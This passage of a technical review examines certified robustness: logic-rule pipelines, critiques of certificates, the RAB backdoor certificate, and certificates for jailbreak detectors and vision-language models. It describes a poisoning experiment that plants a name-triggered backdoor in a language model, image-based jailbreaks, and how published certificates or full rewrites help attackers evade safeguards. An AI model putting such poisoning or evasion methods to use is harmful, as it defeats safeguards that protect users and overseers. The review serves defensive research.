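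These certificates cover only the second stage of the pipeline. There was no good method for certifying the text sensors, so the experiment assumed a change in their confidence instead of deriving it from a change to the article. The preprint also reports 91.3% accuracy without rules or an attack, but 99.7% certified accuracy without rules when confidence can fall by 0.1. Certified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy on the same examples, so the two figures must have different denominators.

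To test on ImageNet photographs, Yang and colleagues built PrimateNet, with sensors for 18 kinds of primate and 7 broader groups such as apes and monkeys. The rules stated which groups contain which animals and which categories exclude each other. When the attacker could reach 10% of the sensors, certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5 was 82.9% with the rules and 47.6% without them. When the attacker could reach half the sensors, it was 55.8% with the rules and 46.4% without them.

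This attacker is weaker than the one in the usual certificate because it reaches only some of the sensors. All the sensors take the same photograph as input, so any change to the photograph would reach all of them. The result without rules barely changes with the number of sensors attacked, which suggests that it was measured only on attacked networks. If so, the comparison favours the pipeline, because most of its sensors were not attacked in the 10% case.

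The PrimateNet results also confirm that an incomplete set of rules can lower certified accuracy. With half the sensors under attack, it fell from 46.4% without rules to 40.4% with only the group rules and 38.6% with only the exclusions. It exceeded the baseline only when the pipeline used both kinds of rules. Rules can make wrong answers more stable, too. With 10% of the sensors under attack, the pipeline certified 94.5% of its answers as unchangeable, but only 82.9% of its answers were both certified and correct. Without rules, the two figures were equal.

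Some attacks don't violate any of the rules. For example, gorillas, chimpanzees and orangutans are all great apes, so the rules can't distinguish them if an attacker completely fools the gorilla sensor. More specific rules could help, but each new attribute needs its own trained sensor.

### Replacing exact inference

The pipeline can handle only a limited number of rules because it requires exact inference. *CARE* replaces this step with a graph convolutional network, a neural network that passes information between connected points. Each point is a statement, and two points are connected if their statements appear in the same rule. Training alternates between fitting the graph network to the probabilities implied by the rules and adjusting the rules' weights. Computing time grows linearly with the number of rules instead of exponentially.

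The graph network's approximation error has no proven limit, so the two-stage certificate would no longer be valid. CARE instead smooths the whole pipeline, passing each noisy copy of the input through all the sensors and the graph network before the vote. The ordinary ℓ2 certificate then applies, even if the graph network follows the rules poorly. The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but not that it is consistent with the rules.

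The largest test used AwA2, a collection of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. CARE had 163 sensor outputs, linked by 1,590 rules. The outputs covered the 50 animals, 85 attributes such as "furry" and 28 broader groups. Exact inference over all of them could involve about 10^49 combinations. At a radius of 2.0, CARE's certified accuracy was 61.8%, compared with 36.0% for the best baseline.

On road signs, the gain was much smaller. Certified accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.4% at a radius of 0.4, and from 51.6% to 51.9% at a radius of 1.2. The high baseline at 0.4 does not fully explain the small gain, because the gain was even smaller at 1.2, where there was far more room for improvement.

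On AwA2, with plain noise training and a radius of 2.0, CARE's certified accuracy rose from 29.2% with 10 extra sensors to 49.0% with 50 and 61.0% with all of them. With 10, CARE beats only the weaker baselines at this radius, although the paper states that 10 are enough to beat the baselines.

CARE's attack experiments are less convincing than its certificates. Most of them altered a picture to fool the main sensor, then ran the rest of the pipeline on the altered picture. On Word50, a set of distorted pictures of five-letter words, accuracy under such an attack was 80.4% at a noise level of 0.12 and an ℓ2 size of 1.2. When the attack also targeted the letter sensors, accuracy was at most 52.6%. The certificates cover these coordinated attacks because they hold for every change within the radius.

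### Rules or extra labels

A pipeline with rules also has more networks than an ordinary classifier, and more labels to train them on. These extra networks and labels could improve robustness without any logic. *CARE* includes two relevant comparisons. The first is with the MultiTask baseline, a single network trained to predict the attributes as well as the animal, so it has the extra labels but no rules. The second keeps CARE's separate sensors but replaces the graph network with a linear classifier, which adds up the sensors' weighted outputs.

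The table gives certified accuracy on AwA2 at σ = 1. The last two rows use a main sensor trained with consistency regularization, which penalizes inconsistent answers on noisy copies of an input.

| System | Radius 0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with plain noise training | 59.6% | 22.8% |
| Smoothing with consistency regularization | 54.0% | 36.0% |
| MultiTask | 51.6% | 34.0% |
| CARE's sensors with a linear classifier | 52.2% | 36.4% |
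| CARE | 85.4% | 61.8% |

At face value, the extra labels and networks contribute almost nothing, and the graph network accounts for nearly all of the gain. Most of that gain is already present at radius 0, where there is no attack. CARE is far better at recognising animals through heavy noise, which mostly explains its larger certificates.

But the comparison with the linear classifier is weak. The classifier receives the main sensor's output, so it could match that sensor's 54.0% at radius 0 by copying it, yet it reaches only 52.2%. When the main sensor is trained on plain noise, the sensor reaches 59.6% and the linear classifier only 51.6%. A better-trained linear classifier might have closed part of the gap with CARE.

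The figures for the linear classifier with plain noise training are identical to those for MultiTask at every radius and noise level. Two different systems would almost certainly differ somewhere, so the two comparisons may not be separate. One set of figures may have been copied, or both may come from the same model.

Even a sound linear comparison would not isolate the effect of the rules, because the graph network is a more powerful model and also trains on the correct labels. A more direct test would keep the graph network and shuffle the rules. If accuracy stayed high, the rules' logic would not be responsible for the gain.

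AwA2 assigns attributes to species rather than to individual photographs. Every picture of a fox has the same list, so the attribute labels add no new information about a particular picture. However, sensors trained on these labels learn to divide the 50 species in many different ways, which gives the pipeline some redundancy when a few sensors fail. The benefit may therefore come partly from the table of which animals share which attributes, whether or not a system expresses that table as logical rules.

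On a test with malicious PDF files, extra labels explain most of the improvement that CARE's introduction reports. Certified accuracy rises from 22.6% to 54.5% when an attacker can change seven of a file's features. MultiTask, which uses the extra labels but not the rest of CARE's pipeline, reaches 53.8%, so the rest adds only 0.7 points. When the attacker can change only five features, the rest of the pipeline adds 4.7 points, raising certified accuracy from 72.7% to 77.4%.

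## What the guarantees leave out and their use in AI safety

When an attacker could attack 10% of the sensors in the PrimateNet test, about one in eight certified answers was wrong. The certificates were still valid because they guarantee only that the attack won't change an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

### Stable answers and correct answers

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) build a wider criticism on this point in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. The certified radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different label, though researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If an attacker has already altered a picture of a stop sign so that the model labels it a speed limit sign, the altered picture can have a certificate too, which guarantees that no small change will restore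 the right label.

Their extreme case is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same label 75% of the vote. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula assigns a certified radius of 0.34 to every image, including random static.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the input. This is true if the attacker's strength is unknown, but not if it has a known limit. If the picture received has a certified radius of 0.5 and the attacker can change pictures by at most 0.4, the original lies inside the certified region and gets the same label, so the attacker didn't cause any mistake in the label. Cullen and colleagues accept this for a bounded attacker, but they doubt whether real attackers keep to the bound.

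Certified accuracy counts a certified answer only if it is correct, so a constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, would score 10% on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common. But measuring certified accuracy requires labelled examples, and a deployed system has no labels for the inputs it receives. Its operators can measure certified accuracy on a test set beforehand and hope that new inputs resemble that set, but they still can't tell which certified answers are wrong.

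Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, distinguish three things that researchers call a certified defence: training that minimises the worst-case error, a measurement on labelled test data, and a check on each new input, with the model abstaining when the check fails. The criticism by Cullen and colleagues applies mainly to the third.

Mangal and colleagues defend robustness to small pixel changes as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. They concede that the attacker usually assumed is unrealistic, because real attackers need not keep their changes small and few control every pixel. But they argue that robustness to small changes is the foundation for robustness to other kinds of change.

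The two positions are compatible. Failing a minimum requirement is a reason not to deploy a model, but passing it does not justify dropping other protections. Cullen and colleagues fear that users will drop them when they hear the word "guarantee". They consider a missing certificate more informative than a certificate, which fits the idea of a minimum requirement quite well.

They also argue that certificates can help attackers. A published radius shows a region with no successful attacks, so an attacker can skip it and search further away. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. The guarantee still holds, since any successful attack must be larger than the radius, but finding one may take fewer attempts. Hiding certificates would probably help only a little, because anyone who can run the base classifier often enough can compute the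 radius.

### Backdoors in the training data

TSS and the pipeline both take the trained model as given. RAB, by Weber and colleagues, deals with backdoor attacks, in which the attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and gives them a false label before the model is trained.

The certificate concerns the vote of many models, each trained on its own noisy copy of the training set. It guarantees that the vote would have had the same winner without the planted patterns, provided that

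√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here ‖δᵢ‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the pattern in the i-th of r poisoned images. R is the radius from randomized smoothing, applied to the whole training set instead of a single image.

The sum grows with the number of poisoned images. With σ = 0.2, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models gives an R of only about 0.49. A pattern of size 0.1 is equivalent to changing one pixel value by about 25 of the 255 brightness levels. With this R, the certificate covers at most 24 images poisoned with such a pattern.

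Models trained on noisy images do badly on clean ones, so RAB also adds noise to each test image. It derives a fixed noise pattern for each model from the contents of the model's file. Since the trained model determines the noise, the noise counts as part of the model and the proof still holds. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adding noise to the test images raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

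The main results are much lower because they include only test images on which the backdoor had fooled an ordinary model. The table shows accuracy on those images for a one-pixel pattern of size 0.1. The filtering defences try to find and remove poisoned training examples but offer no guarantee.

| Dataset | RAB, certified | RAB, under attack | Best filtering defence, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
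| MNIST | 23.5% | 41.2% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 24.5% | 42.9% | 31.4% |
| ImageNette | 15.9% | 38.6% | 47.8% |

For the other two patterns tested, certified accuracy was 23% to 24% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and as low as 9.2% on ImageNette. Benign accuracy fell by at most four points. Filtering did better than RAB on two of the three datasets in the table, so the main argument for RAB is its guarantee.

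Weber and colleagues describe this guarantee as giving the same prediction as training on clean data, but the comparison dataset in their formal definition lacks only the attacker's patterns and keeps the false labels. If an attacker puts a small mark on ten stop signs and labels them as speed limits, the certificate shows that the marks did not change a prediction, but the false labels may have changed it. Certified accuracy in the experiments reflects such damage, but the damage could go unnoticed on a new input without a known label. Weber and colleagues warn that RAB does not protect against an attacker who only changes labels.

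The method also requires training many models. The experiments used 1,000 models for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNette. This was practical because Weber and colleagues started from pretrained models and fine-tuned them on only 0.1% of the training set, or 60 images for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by its most similar training examples, they found a way to compute the vote exactly without training any models. It took 2.5 seconds per input and certified 33% to 42% of the backdoored examples in a spam-filtering test, but less than 2% on images.

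Poisoned text is a different problem. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its answers, none of which contained a German word. A copy of the model trained only on these answers never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Their explanation is that the model learns to connect the behaviour with the name because the clean examples provide a contrast.

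RAB has no perturbation to measure in this experiment, because the trigger is a name and the poison is a list of ordinary numbers. The experiment also undermines the assumption that a smaller share of poisoned data does less harm, since adding clean data cut the poisoned share from 100% to under 5% but made the backdoor stronger.

Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a small image classifier, where the trigger was a white patch in the corner of 500 mislabelled digits. This attack does have a pixel pattern, but the total change is far too large for RAB's guarantee to cover. Even if the patch were a single pixel turned from black to white, the summed size would be √500, or about 22, while R is about 1.2 with σ = 0.5 and 1,000 unanimous models.

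### Certificates for language models

A certificate requires a mathematical description of the changes it covers. A single number can describe a change in brightness, but there is no similar measure for changes in the wording of a sentence. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise has no clear meaning for them. Most researchers therefore count how many tokens or words the attacker changes. This count is a poor guide to meaning because adding "not" can reverse what a sentence means, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it.

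In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), Seferis, Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by certifying only the image. They consider a model that answers questions about pictures, and an attacker who doctors a picture so that the model complies with a harmful request it would normally refuse. They run the model on noisy copies of the picture, keep the text fixed and have a second language model judge each answer as harmful or harmless. If most answers are harmless, the usual formula gives a radius within which no change to the picture alters that majority. The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the text of the request.

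They also prove the certificate remains valid as long as the judge is wrong less than half the time. But the proof assumes the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose only 40% of the answers are harmless, and the judge recognises all of those but also passes half of the harmful ones. It is wrong 30% of the time, yet it labels 70% of the answers harmless, and the method issues a false certificate.

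For text, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify a safety detector, a model that flags harmful prompts before another model answers them. One version makes copies of the prompt with tokens blanked out at random and measures how often the detector flags them. Suppose each token has a one-half chance of being blanked, and an attacker has changed three tokens. All three are blank in one copy out of eight, so the attack has no effect there. In the worst case, it succeeds in all the others, which make up 87.5% of the copies. If the detector flags 95% of the copies of the original prompt, the guarantee is only that it flags at least 7.5% (95% − 87.5%) of the copies of the attacked prompt.

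Replacing tokens with random ones gives a guarantee at least as good as replacing them with blanks. With this method, Chen and colleagues certified a detector built on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. When the attacker could change only tokens in a section added to the prompt, they certified a detector built on Llama-3-8B against an average of 6.41. By comparison, the added text in some of their own attacks was 20 tokens long.

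Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certify text and image together, which matters because a harmless caption and a harmless picture can be offensive in combination. Separate certificates for the two parts don't guarantee the combined answer, since an attacker can stay within each limit and still change it. On 100 memes of this kind, their certificate covered an average of 3.07 tokens added at the end, or 0.33 if the attacker could change tokens anywhere. Both averages are favourable because they include only memes for which at least one of the methods compared had produced a useful certificate.

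The certificates also depend on an unusually low threshold. Delattre and colleagues, following Chen and colleagues, treat an input as unsafe if the filter flags more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies, so one flagged copy in 10,000 is enough. This makes harmful content hard to hide, but it could cause many false alarms on harmless messages. In their attack experiment, the average share of "safe" votes reached about 74% within the certified limits. The certificate held, but an ordinary majority vote would probably have let many of those inputs through.

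Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, replace words with synonyms and discard altered copies whose meaning has drifted. With ChatGPT-3.5, they report average certificates of 1.58 words for classifying sentiment, 3.51 for sorting news and 1.16 for solving mathematical word problems. However, they first have a language model shorten the text to its most important words, and the certificate applies to the shortened version. Changing one word in the original could affect which words the model keeps, so the guarantee may not hold for the text the attacker edits.

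Other guarantees depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, randomly alters characters in copies of a prompt. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds, because an attack's success rate falls gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the assumption with a failure probability estimated from two known kinds of attack. This is more realistic, but the guarantee may not hold for attacks nobody has tried.

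Certification takes a lot of computing. Seferis and colleagues took 38 seconds to process 1,000 noisy copies of each input on four A100 processors. With 100 copies, the time fell to 2.8 seconds, but the average certified radius was about half that with 10,000 copies. The joint certificate of Delattre and colleagues took around 500 seconds on one H100.

For image classifiers, *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by training a second network to predict the vote shares in a single run. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing, and after about 100,000 inputs the method had saved as much computation as the extra training used. But the guarantee assumes that new inputs resemble the data used to calibrate the network, and an attacker has an incentive to choose inputs that don't.

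### Proposals for AI with formal safety guarantees

Some safety researchers want guarantees for whole AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose combining a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

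The Zurich and Illinois papers contain small examples of a world model, a specification and a verifier. In TSS, the world model is a formula for how a rotation or a brightness change alters the pixels. The specification is that the label must stay the same, and the smoothing theorem is the verifier. The theorem is the most useful contribution to a proposal built on these three parts, because it applies to large neural networks.

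The world model and the specification are much further from what the proposal needs. A world model that is a formula for rotating pixels doesn't describe what happens after a car misreads a sign, and a specification that the label stays the same doesn't define safety. The logical rules in the pipeline describe more of the world, such as the shape of a stop sign, but the pipeline uses them to produce its answer, and the certificate doesn't enforce them. None of these certificates address a system that has learned the wrong goal, since it would misbehave without any attacker.

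Critics of formal guarantees focus on the world model. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about a symbolic description of the world, and that nobody can describe the physical world accurately enough for the proof to rule out the most serious threats. The image certificates already have this problem on a small scale, since TSS covers images rotated by software but not images taken with a tilted camera.

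A guarantee for one component can still be useful. Mangal and colleagues cite formal analyses of vision-based control systems which suggest that a more robust vision model can make the whole system provably safer. This works best when engineers can describe the rest of the system well, as they can for an aircraft on a runway. How this would work for a general-purpose assistant is much less clear, because the main difficulty there is stating what counts as harm.

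### Rule-based safeguards for language models

Bo Li has since combined learned models with logical rules in work on language models. In *R²-Guard* (2024), Kang and Li estimate the probability that a message belongs to each of several unsafe categories, then use weighted rules to combine these into an overall probability that it is unsafe. This design closely resembles the sensing-reasoning pipeline, with categories of harm in place of road-sign attributes. *ShieldAgent* (2025), by Chen, Kang and Li, extends the approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as operating a website. It turns written safety policies into rules and checks an agent's actions against them.

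Neither safeguard comes with a robustness certificate. The evidence for both is test results on collections of harmful requests and known attacks. The word "verifiable" in the subtitle of *ShieldAgent* refers to checking particular actions against explicit rules, which does not guarantee that the verdict would stay the same under every change an attacker might make to the input.

In principle, the pipeline's two-stage certificate could apply to R²-Guard, with the category probabilities in place of the sensors' outputs. But that would require certificates for text sensors, which Yang and colleagues lacked. The newer methods certify text sensors only against changes to a few tokens, while someone trying to get past a safeguard can rewrite the whole message.
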